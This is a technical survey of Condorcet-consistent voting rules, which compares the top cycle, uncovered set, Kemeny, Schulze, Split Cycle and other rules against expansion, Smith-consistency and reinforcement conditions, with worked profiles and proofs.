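Someone who wants a smaller choice set will probably reject the step in the proof that adds every alternative that weakly beats a chosen one. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, a rule that chooses c must add b, which beats c, then a, which beats b, then d, which beats a. Yet all three voters prefer c to d. The critic can accept that d should win when only a and d are available, but argue that c's presence is a reason to reject d from the larger set. β⁺ rules out such reasons. It treats a choice from a pair as a judgement that holds in every larger set, and the proof applies these judgements one after another around a cycle, which is hard to justify when the group's preferences are not transitive.

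A weaker expansion condition, known as γ, is less open to this objection:

C(S) ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S ∪ T).

γ requires a rule to choose an alternative from the union of two sets if it chooses that alternative from each of them. For the ballots cab and abc, γ requires both a and c, because majority rule chooses each of them from every pair that contains it. Choosing only the intermediate winner a violates γ. γ does not require b, which loses to a. By the same reasoning, every rule that satisfies γ and decides pairs by majority satisfies Fishburn's inclusive principle. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, the uncovered set, a refinement of the top cycle that satisfies γ, is {a,b,c}, which leaves out d.

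The Schwartz set violates even γ. Suppose c beats b, b beats d, d beats c, and a beats c but ties with b and d. The Schwartz sets of {a,b} and {b,c,d} both contain b. But the Schwartz set of all four alternatives is {a}, because a strictly reaches the other three and none of them strictly reaches a.

A more radical critic could reject all conditions that compare choices from different sets. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a modest person who will not take the largest piece of cake, so their choice depends on which other pieces are there. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that redefining the options to include the pieces left for other people makes the choices consistent again.

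A defender of β⁺ can also argue that the choice set is only a shortlist. If it includes a but not d, and the tie-break selects a, the majority who prefer d to a can complain that d was never considered. Only a dominant set rules out every such complaint. This is a fair point, but it gives more weight to the two voters who prefer d to a than to the three who prefer c to d.

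## Which voting rules are Condorcet-consistent: Fishburn's comparison of 1977 and later rules

Bordes's theorem singles out the top cycle only for people who accept the condition β⁺. Those who want smaller choice sets can use other Condorcet-consistent rules, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) reports that theorists have catalogued dozens. In his 1977 article *Condorcet Social Choice Functions*, Fishburn compared nine of them: the rules of Black, Copeland, Dodgson, Kemeny, Nanson, Schwartz and Young, the minimax rule, and a new rule of his own.

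All nine return the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one, so Fishburn judged them by further conditions, including Smith consistency, monotonicity and homogeneity. He thought Smith consistency was the most compelling extension of Condorcet's principle, and Brandt reports that he found it hard to imagine an objection to it that would not also count against the principle itself. Monotonicity requires that a winner never lose by rising on some ballots. Homogeneity requires that the outcome stay the same when each voter is replaced by the same number of identical voters.

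Fishburn's own function compares the alternatives by what beats them. An alternative x eliminates y if everything that beats x also beats y, and something beats y but not x. The function returns the alternatives that nothing eliminates. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) gives an example with six alternatives:

- c and d beat a
- a beats b
- b and f beat c
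- b, c, e and f beat d
- a and c beat e
- a, b and e beat f

Alternative b eliminates e and f, and c eliminates d, so the function returns {a,b,c}, while the top cycle contains all six alternatives. The function is one version of the uncovered set, and it always chooses from inside the top cycle. Every member of the top cycle beats every alternative outside it. If x is a member and y is not, anything that beats x is also a member and therefore beats y, so x eliminates y.

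Fishburn concluded that this function seemed to have an advantage over the other eight. *On the Fishburn social choice function* reaches the same conclusion with different properties and a longer list of rules. But Felsenthal (2010), after reviewing 17 voting procedures, prefers Copeland's and Kemeny's. Brandt recommends several others, including ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, partly because a computer can find their winners quickly. These authors disagree because they use different lists of desirable properties, but every rule they favour is Smith-consistent.

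### How much a rule needs to know

Fishburn also sorted rules by the information they use. A C1 rule depends only on the majority relation. A C2 rule depends on the majority margins but not on the majority relation alone. All other rules are C3. So the majoritarian rules are C1, and the pairwise rules are C1 or C2.

A rule is C3 if it gives different outcomes for two profiles with the same margins. Plurality voting is an example. In one profile of nine voters, four have the ranking abc, three have cba and two have bac. In another, three have acb, three have bca, two have bac and one has abc. In both profiles, b beats a by 5 to 4, and a and b each beat c by 6 to 3. Plurality voting elects a in the first profile, where a has four first places, c has three and b has two. It elects b in the second, where five voters rank b first.

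Another way is to add two voters with opposite rankings. This leaves every margin unchanged, so a C1 or C2 rule must ignore them.

Fishburn's classes reflect whether pairwise comparisons are enough to compute a rule, so a rule in a higher class can require less counting. Brandt and colleagues point out that plurality, a C3 rule, needs only the number of voters who rank each alternative first, while Borda's rule, a C2 rule, can be seen as needing the number of voters who put each alternative in each place.

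McGarvey's theorem shows that every majority relation comes from some profile. Debord proved in 1987 that any set of margins can also occur, as long as they are all odd or all even. This follows from McGarvey's construction, in which each pair of voters raises one margin by two and changes no other. We add these pairs to an empty profile for even margins and to a single ballot for odd margins. We can therefore describe an example by its margins alone.

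### The rules and the verdicts

As before, Copeland's rule selects the alternatives with the highest number of wins minus losses, and minimax selects those whose worst defeat is smallest. Several of the other rules are new here or need a precise definition.

- **Runoff** holds a majority vote between the two alternatives with the most first places.
- **Instant runoff** repeatedly deletes the alternative with the fewest first places, until one has a majority of them.
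- **Young's rule** returns the alternatives that need the fewest voters removed to become weak Condorcet winners.
- **Kemeny's rule**, as an SCC, returns every alternative that comes first in some ranking with the greatest support.
- **Ranked pairs** goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It returns every alternative that, for some ordering of equal margins, has no kept majority against it.
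- **Schulze's rule** looks at chains of alternatives. The strength of a chain is the smallest margin of any alternative in it over the next. An alternative x wins if, for every y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest from y to x.
- **Split Cycle** says that x defeats y if x beats y by a margin greater than the strength of every chain from y to x. It returns the undefeated alternatives.

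| Rule | Condorcet-consistent | Smith-consistent | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no | full ballots (C3) |
| Runoff | no | no | full ballots (C3) |
| Instant runoff | no | no | full ballots (C3) |
| Borda | no | no | margins (C2) |
| Black | yes | no | margins (C2) |
| Nanson | yes | yes | margins (C2) |
| Baldwin | yes | yes | margins (C2) |
| Dodgson | yes | no | full ballots (C3) |
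| Young | yes | no | full ballots (C3) |
| Copeland | yes | yes | majority relation (C1) |
| Minimax | yes | no | margins (C2) |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | margins (C2) |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | margins (C2) |
| Schulze | yes | yes | margins (C2) |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | margins (C2) |

Many of these rules agree when three alternatives form a majority cycle. If four voters rank the alternatives abc, three bca and two cab, then minimax, Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Young's rules, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle all elect a, setting aside the one-vote majority for c over a, as Condorcet proposed for three alternatives. Copeland's rule returns all three.

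The rules give different results with more alternatives. For the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, Kemeny's rule returns {b}, because the ranking bcdae contradicts only the one-vote majority for a over b. Black's rule returns {c}, and Copeland's and Dodgson's rules return {b,c}. Minimax, Young's rule, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle return {a,b,c}. None of these rules returns d, although d belongs to the top cycle.

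### Rules that miss the Condorcet winner

In the profile with four abc, three cba and two bac voters, b is the Condorcet winner. Plurality elects a. In a runoff, a beats c by 6 to 3. Instant runoff eliminates b first and transfers its two votes to a, which again wins by 6 to 3. All three rules fail to elect b because only two voters rank it first and the rules never compare it directly with a. In the other profile with the same margins, five voters rank b first, so all three rules elect it.

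Condorcet winners have probably lost real elections. Burlington, Vermont, used instant runoff to elect its mayor in 2009. Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes and Bob Kiss won, but according to one analysis that Brandt and colleagues cite, a third candidate, Andy Montroll, was the Condorcet winner. The city later repealed the system. In France, which elects its president by a runoff, survey data suggest that François Bayrou may have been the Condorcet winner in 2012, although he came fifth in the first round. This is less certain, because it depends on how the analysts correct for bias in the sample.

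Borda's rule uses margins, but neither it nor any other scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent. An alternative's Borda score depends on the sum of its margins, so a rival can make up for a narrow defeat by the Condorcet winner with large victories over other alternatives. Copeland's rule is Condorcet-consistent because it replaces each margin in that sum with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A Condorcet winner then scores m − 1, and every other alternative scores less.

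### Rules that stay inside the top cycle

A rule that always chooses from the top cycle is also Condorcet-consistent, so for these rules a single proof is enough to fill in both columns of the table.

Suppose the top cycle has k members and some of the m alternatives lie outside it. Each member beats all m − k outsiders and can lose only to the other k − 1 members, so its Copeland score is at least m − 2k + 1. An outsider loses to all k members and can beat at most the m − k − 1 other outsiders, so its score is at most m − 2k − 1. Every member therefore scores higher than every outsider, so all Copeland winners are in the top cycle.

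Kemeny's rule chooses the rankings with the greatest support, and these place the whole top cycle above every other alternative. If a ranking places an alternative outside the top cycle above a member of it, then somewhere in the ranking an outsider stands immediately above a member. A majority prefers the member, so swapping the two increases the ranking's support. The same argument applies to every dominant set, so Kemeny's rankings satisfy Smith's original criterion, which concerns whole rankings.

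Nanson's and Baldwin's rules repeatedly delete alternatives with low Borda scores. Let T be the top cycle of the original profile, and suppose that some members of T and some outsiders remain. The margins of the remaining members over all other remaining alternatives have a positive sum, because the margins between members cancel, since g(x,y) = −g(y,x), and the margins over outsiders are all positive. At least one member therefore has an above-average Borda score. Neither rule deletes such an alternative, so a member of T survives the round. The process stops only when all scores are equal, which cannot happen while outsiders remain. Every outsider is therefore eventually deleted, and the winners all belong to T.

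In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) proposed the rule of that name and proved that its choice set always contains the winners under ranked pairs and Schulze's rule. Proving that Split Cycle is Condorcet-consistent therefore proves it for the other two rules as well.

1. Let x be a member of the top cycle and y an outsider. A chain from y to x must at some point step from an outsider to a member, and the margin of that step is negative. The margin of x over y is positive, so x defeats y under Split Cycle. Only members can win.
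2. If x defeats y under Split Cycle, the margin of x over y is greater than the strength of any chain from y to x. The single step from x to y is itself a chain, so the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than any in the other direction. Schulze's rule therefore rejects y.
3. If y wins under ranked pairs although x beats it, the rule must have discarded the majority for x over y. It does this only if it has already kept a chain of majorities from y to x, all with margins at least as large. So x does not defeat y under Split Cycle.

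Each of the three rules must also return at least one winner. Ranked pairs does so because the majorities it keeps contain no cycle, so at least one alternative is unbeaten among them. The defeats under Split Cycle cannot form a cycle either. If they did, the smallest margin in the cycle would have to exceed the strength of the chain formed by the other steps, which is impossible because their margins are all at least as large.

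For Schulze's rule, let S(x,y) be the strength of the strongest chain from x to y, and call x ahead of y if S(x,y) > S(y,x). This relation is transitive, so some alternative has nothing ahead of it. To prove transitivity, suppose x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, but x is not ahead of z. Joining two chains gives a chain as strong as the weaker of them, so S(x,z) is at least the smaller of S(x,y) and S(y,z). Since x is not ahead of z, the same is true of S(z,x). If S(x,y) is the smaller, going from y through z to x gives S(y,x) ≥ S(x,y), which contradicts x being ahead of y. If S(y,z) is the smaller, going from z through x to y gives S(z,y) ≥ S(y,z), which contradicts y being ahead of z.

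Split Cycle can return more alternatives than Schulze's rule. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 4, while d beats a by 2 and a ties with c. The chain from a through b and c to d has strength 4, and the strongest chain from d to a has strength 2, so Schulze's rule puts a ahead of d. It likewise puts a ahead of b and c, and therefore elects a alone. Under Split Cycle, a cannot defeat d because it does not beat d head-to-head, and the choice set is {a,c,d}.

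Holliday and Pacuit think it would be hard to explain to d's supporters why d should lose to an alternative that it beats. One could reply that a's only defeat is by 2, while d's is by 4. Holliday and Pacuit also ran simulations with seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters. In more than half of the profiles where Schulze's rule returned fewer winners, some candidate lost only because a candidate that it beats had entered the race.

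### Condorcet-consistent rules that leave the top cycle

The remaining four rules with a "yes" in only one column are minimax, Young's, Dodgson's and Black's. Black's rule is Condorcet-consistent by construction, and Dodgson's rule is Condorcet-consistent because a Condorcet winner needs no swaps. Under minimax, a Condorcet winner is the only alternative with no defeat. Under Young's rule, it is the only alternative that needs no voters removed, because every other alternative loses to it.

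Minimax is not Smith-consistent. Suppose 15 voters rank a, b and c, five in each of the orders abc, bca and cab. In each group of five, two voters rank d first and three rank it last. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 10 to 5. Each of them also beats d by 9 to 6, so the top cycle is {a,b,c} and d is the Condorcet loser. The worst defeats of a, b and c each have a margin of 5, while d's worst defeat has a margin of 3, so minimax elects d.

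Young's rule also elects d. Removing three of the voters who rank d last leaves d tied with every rival at six votes each. Each of the other alternatives loses one contest by 5 votes, so it needs at least five removals to avoid defeat.

Electing d can be defended. Whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers some other one. That majority has ten voters if a, b or c wins, but only nine if d wins. If two of the voters who rank d last had ranked it first, d would have been the Condorcet winner. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* justifies Condorcet's principle by pointing out that if any alternative other than the Condorcet winner is elected, a majority could unite behind a single replacement. Someone who accepts this reason could extend it to cycles by keeping that majority as small as possible, as minimax does. This is an argument against Smith consistency that does not count against Condorcet's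 principle, though Fishburn found such an argument hard to imagine.

However, the argument counts the three majorities against d as separate complaints, even though they consist of the same nine voters, who all rank d last. Minimax also has the flaw that it still elects d if all 15 voters reverse their rankings, because d then becomes the Condorcet winner.

Dodgson's rule does not elect d here. It adds up the swaps that an alternative needs against all its rivals, so d needs two swaps against each of three and a needs only three against c. But when d's defeats are narrower, Dodgson's rule can elect a Condorcet loser as well. In an example of Hannu Nurmi's that Brandt quotes, the ballots are:

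- 10 voters: dabc
- 8 voters: bcad
- 7 voters: cabd
- 4 voters: dcab

Alternative d loses to each of the others by 15 to 14. It would become the Condorcet winner if one voter with the ranking cabd moved it up three places, which takes three adjacent swaps. Alternative c loses to b by 18 to 11 and needs four swaps, a needs five and b needs seven. Dodgson's rule therefore elects d, although 15 of the 29 voters rank it last. Minimax and Young's rule also elect d.

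Black's rule failed in the nine-voter profile that it was tested on earlier, and the margins show how easily this can happen. Let a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each by 1. Let each of the three beat both d and e by 1, and let d beat e by 9. All these margins are odd, so by Debord's theorem some electorate produces them, and eleven voters are enough:

- 4 voters: deabc
- 4 voters: cbade
- 1 voter each: abcde, cabde, edbca

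The margins of a, b and c each add up to 2, those of d to 6 and those of e to −12. There is no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects d, which has the highest Borda score but is outside the top cycle {a,b,c}. The same happens with any odd margin of 7 or more for d over e. When there are two or more alternatives, Black's rule never elects a Condorcet loser, because a Condorcet loser's Borda score is below average. Electing an alternative outside the top cycle is therefore a less serious fault in Black's rule than in the other three rules.

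### Counting swaps and removals

Fishburn called Dodgson's rule "the least attractive function in my opinion". He objected that it is hard to compute and violates both monotonicity and Smith consistency. It fails monotonicity because it is a C3 function. The number of swaps an alternative needs depends on which others stand between it and the rival it has to overtake.

For example, suppose five voters submit the ballots bcda, cdab, cbad, abcd and abcd. Alternative a loses only to c, by 3 to 2, but no voter ranks c directly above a, so a needs two swaps to become the Condorcet winner. Alternatives b and c need one each, so Dodgson's rule returns {b,c}. If two more voters submit the opposite rankings cabd and dbac, the margins stay the same, but a can now overtake c with one swap on the ballot cabd, so the rule returns {a,b,c}.

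Brandt quotes an example of Fishburn's in which this dependence makes a winner lose by rising. There are 43 voters:

- 15 voters: cadb
- 9 voters: bdca
- 9 voters: abdc
- 5 voters: acbd
- 5 voters: bacd

Alternative a loses only to c, by 24 to 19, and needs three swaps. Alternative c loses only to b, by 23 to 20. Two more votes would reverse that result, but every ballot with b above c has another alternative between them, so c needs four swaps. Dodgson's rule elects a. If two of the bacd voters come to prefer a to b and submit abcd, b is directly above c on their ballots, so c needs only two swaps and wins.

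Young's rule also depends on more than the margins, because removing a voter affects several contests at once. With the ballots abdc, bcda and cadb, each of a, b and c needs one removal. Alternative d loses to all three by 2 to 1, but no voter ranks d last, so removing one voter cannot undo all three defeats, and d needs all the voters removed. Young's rule returns {a,b,c}. Adding two voters with the opposite ballots abcd and dcba leaves every margin unchanged, but removing the abcd voter now leaves d tied with everything, so the rule returns all four.

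Fishburn showed that neither Dodgson's nor Young's rule is homogeneous. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* studies a repair that replaces each voter with q identical ones, divides the number of swaps or removals by q, and lets q grow without limit. In Brandt's twelve-voter example of inhomogeneity, a needs 2q + 1 swaps and d needs q + 3 when q voters replace each one. Divided by q, these totals approach 2 for a and 1 for d, so d wins under the repaired rule however many copies of the electorate vote. The repaired version of Dodgson's rule is also much easier to compute, because it can be solved by linear programming. But as Brandt notes, it still violates monotonicity and can choose alternatives outside the top cycle.

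Papers also differ over what Dodgson's rule is. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) denies Brandt and Harrenstein's claim that it obeys Fishburn's strict principle, probably because they define the rule differently. Brandt and colleagues describe a variant that counts the swaps an alternative needs to become a weak Condorcet winner, and note that some researchers use it without saying so. Under this variant, a weak Condorcet winner needs no swaps and any other alternative needs at least one, so the rule obeys the principle. Under the usual definition, a tie still requires a swap, and the rule violates the principle.

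Computer scientists later supported Fishburn's complaint about computation by proving that finding the winner under Dodgson's, Young's or Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. For Kemeny's rule, the problem is NP-hard even with four voters, if the number of alternatives is large. Copeland's rule, minimax, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle have fast algorithms. Ranked pairs also has one if the order of equal margins is fixed in advance, but deciding whether an alternative wins under some order is NP-hard.

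### Restricting a rule to the top cycle

Any rule becomes Smith-consistent if the alternatives outside the top cycle are first deleted from the ballots, as Black's rule did. This works even for plurality. With four abc, three cba and two bac voters, the top cycle is {b}, so b is the only alternative left and wins. In the 15-voter profile, deleting d leaves a symmetrical cycle, and minimax returns {a,b,c}. In Nurmi's profile, deletion leaves 10 abc, 8 bca and 11 cab ballots. Minimax, Dodgson's and Young's rules then all elect c, which loses to b by 7 votes, while a loses to c by 9 and b loses to a by 13.

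Brandt traces the practice of applying Dodgson's rule only within the top cycle to a comment in Dodgson's 1876 pamphlet. Nicolaus Tideman, who invented ranked pairs, also proposed a version of instant runoff that deletes all alternatives outside the top cycle before each elimination.

A restricted rule also satisfies independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, meaning that removing an alternative outside the top cycle never changes the result. Suppose we remove an outsider y. Every member of the top cycle T still beats every remaining outsider, so T is still dominant. If a smaller set inside T were now dominant, it would have been dominant before, since every member of T beats y. The top cycle is therefore the same, and so are the ballots once every alternative outside it is deleted.

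Copeland's and Kemeny's rules, ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle have this property without any restriction. Under Copeland's rule, for example, each outsider adds exactly one win to the score of every member. Nanson's original rule is Smith-consistent but lacks the property. For the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, it deletes d and e and returns {a,b,c}. Without e, which every voter ranks last, the Borda scores are 4 for a, 5 for b, 6 for c and 3 for d, with an average of 4.5. The rule then deletes a and d and returns {b}, because b beats c by two votes to one. The presence of e had kept a's score above the average.

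*Stable Voting* (2021) describes a rule that considers the pairs (x,y) in which x is a Split Cycle winner, from the largest margin of x over y to the smallest, and elects the first x that would win under the same procedure if y were removed. The rule is Smith-consistent, and when no two margins are equal, deleting the alternatives outside the top cycle first doesn't change the result. When some margins are equal, an alternative outside the top cycle may break a tie. For example, if a, b and c form a symmetrical cycle and all beat a fourth alternative, their margins over the fourth can decide the winner, whereas deleting the fourth first leaves all three as winners. Whether using these margins is an improvement depends on whether a large victory over an alternative outside the top cycle should count.

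## Combining electorates: the conflict with reinforcement, 1973 to 1978

When there are three or more alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee that an alternative among the winners in each of two districts will also be among the winners when the districts pool their ballots. This problem affects all nine rules in Fishburn's comparison and the top cycle.

### Reinforcement and scoring rules

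Let R and R′ be the profiles of two electorates with no voter in common, and let R + R′ be the profile of all their voters together. An SCC f is reinforcing if

f(R + R′) = f(R) ∩ f(R′) whenever f(R) ∩ f(R′) is not empty.

Reinforcement requires the joint electorate to elect exactly the alternatives that both electorates choose, if there are any. If one electorate chooses {a,b} and the other {b}, together they must choose {b}. Young and Levenglick call this condition consistency and compare it to a Pareto principle for subgroups, under which two committees that reach the same decision separately should also reach it when they meet together.

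Every scoring rule is reinforcing, because an alternative's score in the joint electorate is the sum of its scores in the two parts. If x has the highest score in both parts, it has the highest total, and any alternative that scores below x in either part has a lower total. The same argument covers compound scoring rules, which use a second set of points to break ties under the first and may use a third to break any that remain. One such rule elects the Borda winner with the most first places.

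Smith in 1973, and Young soon afterwards, proved that the anonymous, neutral and reinforcing SCCs are exactly the compound scoring rules. According to *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules*, Young's proof is the shorter and clearer of the two.

1. By anonymity, only the number of voters with each ranking matters. If an electorate has exactly one voter for each of the m! rankings, neutrality requires the rule to return A. By reinforcement, adding this electorate to another never changes the outcome.
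2. If x wins in two profiles, it also wins when they merge, so the profiles in which x wins form a convex region in the space of voter counts. The same is true of y, and a plane separates the two regions. A weighted count of ballots therefore decides between x and y. By neutrality, the weight of a ballot depends only on the places i and j that it gives to x and y. Call this weight w(i,j).
3. Take three ballots in which x, y and z rotate through the places i, j and k. By symmetry, these ballots cannot favour any of the three, so w(i,j) + w(j,k) + w(k,i) = 0. This holds for all places only if w(i,j) = sᵢ − sⱼ for some fixed points s₁, …, sₘ. The rule therefore compares scores, and further sets of points can only break ties.

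The theorem implies a conflict with Condorcet's principle, because no scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent. The only scoring rule that always includes the Condorcet winner gives every place the same value, so an anonymous, neutral and reinforcing SCC must always return all of A even if it is only weakly Condorcet-consistent. Every dominant set rule is weakly Condorcet-consistent, so this trivial rule is also the only dominant set rule that is anonymous, neutral and reinforcing.

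### A proof with nine voters

The conflict does not depend on anonymity or neutrality. Consider two electorates:

- s: 2 voters abc, 2 voters cab, 2 voters bca
- t: 2 voters bac, 1 voter abc

In t, b beats a by 2 to 1 and c by 3 to 0, so b is the Condorcet winner. In the joint electorate, a beats both b and c by 5 to 4, so a is the Condorcet winner.

Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule is reinforcing. If b is among its winners in s, then b wins in both s and t, so reinforcement requires the rule to return {b} for s + t, while Condorcet consistency requires {a}. If a is among the winners in s, let t instead consist of two voters acb and one voter cab. Then a wins in t, but c is the Condorcet winner in s + t. If c is among the winners in s, two voters cba and one voter bca give the same contradiction, with b as the Condorcet winner in s + t. The rule must return at least one of the three candidates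 for s, so no Condorcet-consistent rule is reinforcing.

With more alternatives, the extra ones can go at the bottom of every ballot. The proof still works if the rule elects a, b or c in s, as any Pareto-optimal rule must. A rule that is not Pareto-optimal might elect only an alternative that every voter ranks below those three, say d. In that case, we add two voters who rank d first and a second, and one who ranks a first and d second. Alternative d is the Condorcet winner among these three voters, so reinforcement requires the joint electorate to elect d. But a is the Condorcet winner there, beating d and b by 7 to 2 and c by 5 to 4.

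The proof uses only the half of the reinforcement condition that requires an alternative chosen by both electorates to be among the joint winners. Using the whole condition, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, found by computer search that the conflict arises with three alternatives and eight voters. They have a human-readable proof only for anonymous rules. Eight is the minimum, since they also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that is reinforcing for up to seven voters.

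If the rule is anonymous and neutral, five voters suffice. Start with the two ballots abc and bac. The rule cannot choose c, because it must return {c} for a single cab voter, and reinforcement would then make c the winner for all three voters, although a is their Condorcet winner. By symmetry it must return {a,b}. Now add the cycle abc, bca, cab, for which the rule must return all three alternatives. By reinforcement it must return {a,b} for the five voters together, but a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, so Condorcet consistency requires {a}. In this joint profile, a and b each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them equal scores. The profile therefore also proves that no scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent, which Condorcet showed with 81 voters.

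Reinforcement and Condorcet consistency agree when two electorates have the same Condorcet winner, since that alternative also wins every pairwise vote in the joint electorate. Using Fishburn's strict principle, Young and Levenglick show that the two conditions conflict once the domain extends beyond profiles with a Condorcet winner. Suppose the rule chooses x in a profile with no weak Condorcet winner, so some y beats x. Now add a large group of voters who all rank x and y in the top two places and who together prefer x to y by the margin by which y beat x. In the joint electorate x and y tie and beat everything else, so the strict principle requires {x,y}. But reinforcement requires {x}, because the rule chooses x in the original profile and x is the Condorcet winner in the added group.

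### Saari's case against the Condorcet winner

The proof can also serve as an argument against Condorcet's principle. The electorate s treats the three alternatives equally, with two voters ranking each one first, two ranking it second and two ranking it third, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. Yet adding these six voters to t changes the Condorcet winner from b to a. On this argument, s should not change the result because it gives no reason to prefer any alternative.

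The mathematician Donald Saari makes the strongest version of this case in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999). He argues that ballots forming such a cycle should cancel, and that Condorcet's 81-voter example supports Borda's rule once they do. The profile contains ten copies of the cycle abc, bca, cab and one of the reverse cycle acb, cba, bac. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 20 voters with abc and 28 with bac. All 48 rank c last, and b, Borda's winner, beats a, the Condorcet winner of the full profile, by 28 to 20.

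The mathematics behind the cancellation is a unique split of the majority margins into two parts. With m alternatives and Borda scores B,

g(x,y) = (2/m)(B(x) − B(y)) + c(x,y),

where the values c(x,y) for any fixed x add up to zero. The first part depends only on differences in Borda scores, and the second, the cyclic part, does not affect Borda scores at all. With three alternatives, the cyclic part is the same for a over b, b over c and c over a. It equals one third of the sum of those three margins. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, calls this sum the spin and notes that electrical engineers use the same split for currents in a circuit.

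| Margins | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| s | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s + t | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Cyclic part of s + t | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Borda part of s + t | −2/3 | 10/3 | −8/3 |

The margins of s are entirely cyclic, so adding s to t leaves the Borda part unchanged, and b has one more Borda point than a in both t and s + t. But the cyclic part is large enough to turn b's lead over a into a one-vote defeat.

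With three alternatives, Saari proves that every disagreement between Borda's ranking and the majority relation comes from the cyclic part. Suppose the Borda order is x, then y, then z. For y to be the Condorcet winner, the cyclic part must favour y over x by more than x's lead over y in the Borda part, but by less than y's lead over z in the Borda part. In s + t, the cyclic part is 5/3, and these two leads are 2/3 and 8/3.

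Saari also argues that the cyclic part misleads because counting each pair separately loses the information that voters have transitive preferences. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce two-to-one majorities for a over b, b over c and c over a. Three irrational voters would produce the same counts if two of them preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, and the third had the opposite preferences. Saari therefore considers the Condorcet winner a suspect standard for judging other rules.

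### Does a balanced cycle count for nothing?

Although s produces a three-way tie, four of its six voters prefer a to b. If c withdrew, the joint electorate would elect a over b by five votes to four, even under Borda's rule, which reduces to majority rule for two alternatives. Under the cancellation argument, therefore, the six ballots have no effect while c is available but decide the outcome once c is gone, even though c has the lowest Borda score in both t and s + t. Someone who accepts Nash independence will see this as a reason to reject the cancellation.

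Another reply uses Zwicker's result that even one voter's ranking has a cyclic part, hidden by a larger Borda part. A single abc ballot gives a margin of 1 to a over b, to b over c and to a over c. Its cyclic part is a margin of 1/3 to a over b, to b over c and to c over a. Removing it leaves margins of 2/3 for a over b and for b over c, and 4/3 for a over c. So discarding cyclic parts counts the voter's preference for a over c twice as heavily as each of the other two. This is Borda's assumption that the steps between places are equal, and a supporter of Condorcet, who gives each voter one vote on each pair, has no reason to accept it.

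These replies show that the cancellation is not neutral between the two sides, though they do not prove Borda wrong. Anyone who thinks a ballot's ranking of c is evidence about the strength of a preference between a and b can still find Saari's example persuasive. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* similarly accepts that neither side of the wider dispute has arguments that would convince the other, though it rejects both Saari's objections to majority rule and his positive case for Borda. It also maintains that Saari's objections apply to deciding each pair separately by majority, not to Condorcet's proposal for dealing with all the pairs together.

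### Rankings instead of winners

Young and Levenglick reconciled reinforcement with Condorcet's principle by having the rule return rankings instead of winning alternatives. A preference function assigns to each profile a non-empty set of rankings of all the alternatives, usually containing just one. Reinforcement keeps the same form but applies to rankings, so if the function selects any of the same rankings for two electorates, it must select exactly those shared rankings for the combined electorate.

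They call a preference function "Condorcet" if it satisfies two conditions. If a majority prefers x to y, no chosen ranking places y immediately above x. If x and y tie and are neighbours in a chosen ranking, swapping them gives another chosen ranking. A Condorcet winner must then come first in every chosen ranking, since any alternative immediately above it would violate the first condition.

Their theorem, published in 1978, states that Kemeny's rule, which chooses the rankings with the greatest support, is the only neutral preference function that is both reinforcing and Condorcet in this sense. Anonymity follows from the other conditions. Kemeny's rule is reinforcing for the same reason as scoring rules, except that the points go to rankings instead of alternatives. A ranking's support in the joint electorate is the sum of its support in the two parts, so if any rankings are best in both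 parts, they are exactly the best rankings overall.

The nine voters show how the conflict disappears:

| Electorate | Best rankings under Kemeny's rule | Alternatives that come first |
|---|---|---|
| t | bac | b |
| s | abc, bca, cab | a, b, c |
| s + t | abc | a |

Both electorates have b among their winners, but they have no best ranking in common, since the only best ranking for s that puts b first is bca. Reinforcement for rankings therefore places no restriction on s + t, and the rule can put a first.

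The same ballots also show why a reinforcing rule for rankings cannot treat s as irrelevant, even though the balanced cycle in s gives no reason to prefer one alternative to another. The majorities in t agree with bac on every pair, so a Condorcet preference function must return only bac. Those in s + t agree with abc, so it must return only abc. If bac were among the best rankings in s, reinforcement would require bac for s + t. So the function must exclude bac for s and, by symmetry, acb and cba. It must return the other three rankings, which s supports better because each agrees with two of its three majorities, whereas each excluded ranking agrees with only one.

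This argument determines what to do with a cycle and is one step in the uniqueness proof. The rest of the proof shows that the outcome depends only on the margins, then uses convex regions much as the Smith–Young theorem does, with rankings in place of alternatives. Young and Levenglick also prove a stronger result. Suppose we replace the two Condorcet conditions with the requirement that, when an alternative ties with every other, swapping it with any neighbour in a chosen ranking gives another chosen ranking. Then there are only three neutral and reinforcing preference functions: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses all of Kemeny's rankings, and the rule that always returns every ranking.

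Reinforcement for rankings imposes no condition when two committees agree on the best alternative but disagree about the rest. Young and Levenglick consider it intuitively less strict than the version for winners, though neither strictly implies the other. Changing the output from winners to rankings therefore solves the problem for a body that needs a complete ranking, such as a committee ordering projects by priority. It is less satisfactory for electing one person to an office. Kemeny's rule, used only to pick winners, is a Condorcet-consistent SCC and still violates reinforcement. If b is among the winners in both districts and then loses the joint election, b's supporters are unlikely to be satisfied by the explanation that the districts ranked the other candidates differently.

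## How large the top cycle can be: agendas, Pareto dominance and smaller sets, 1976 to 1986 and after

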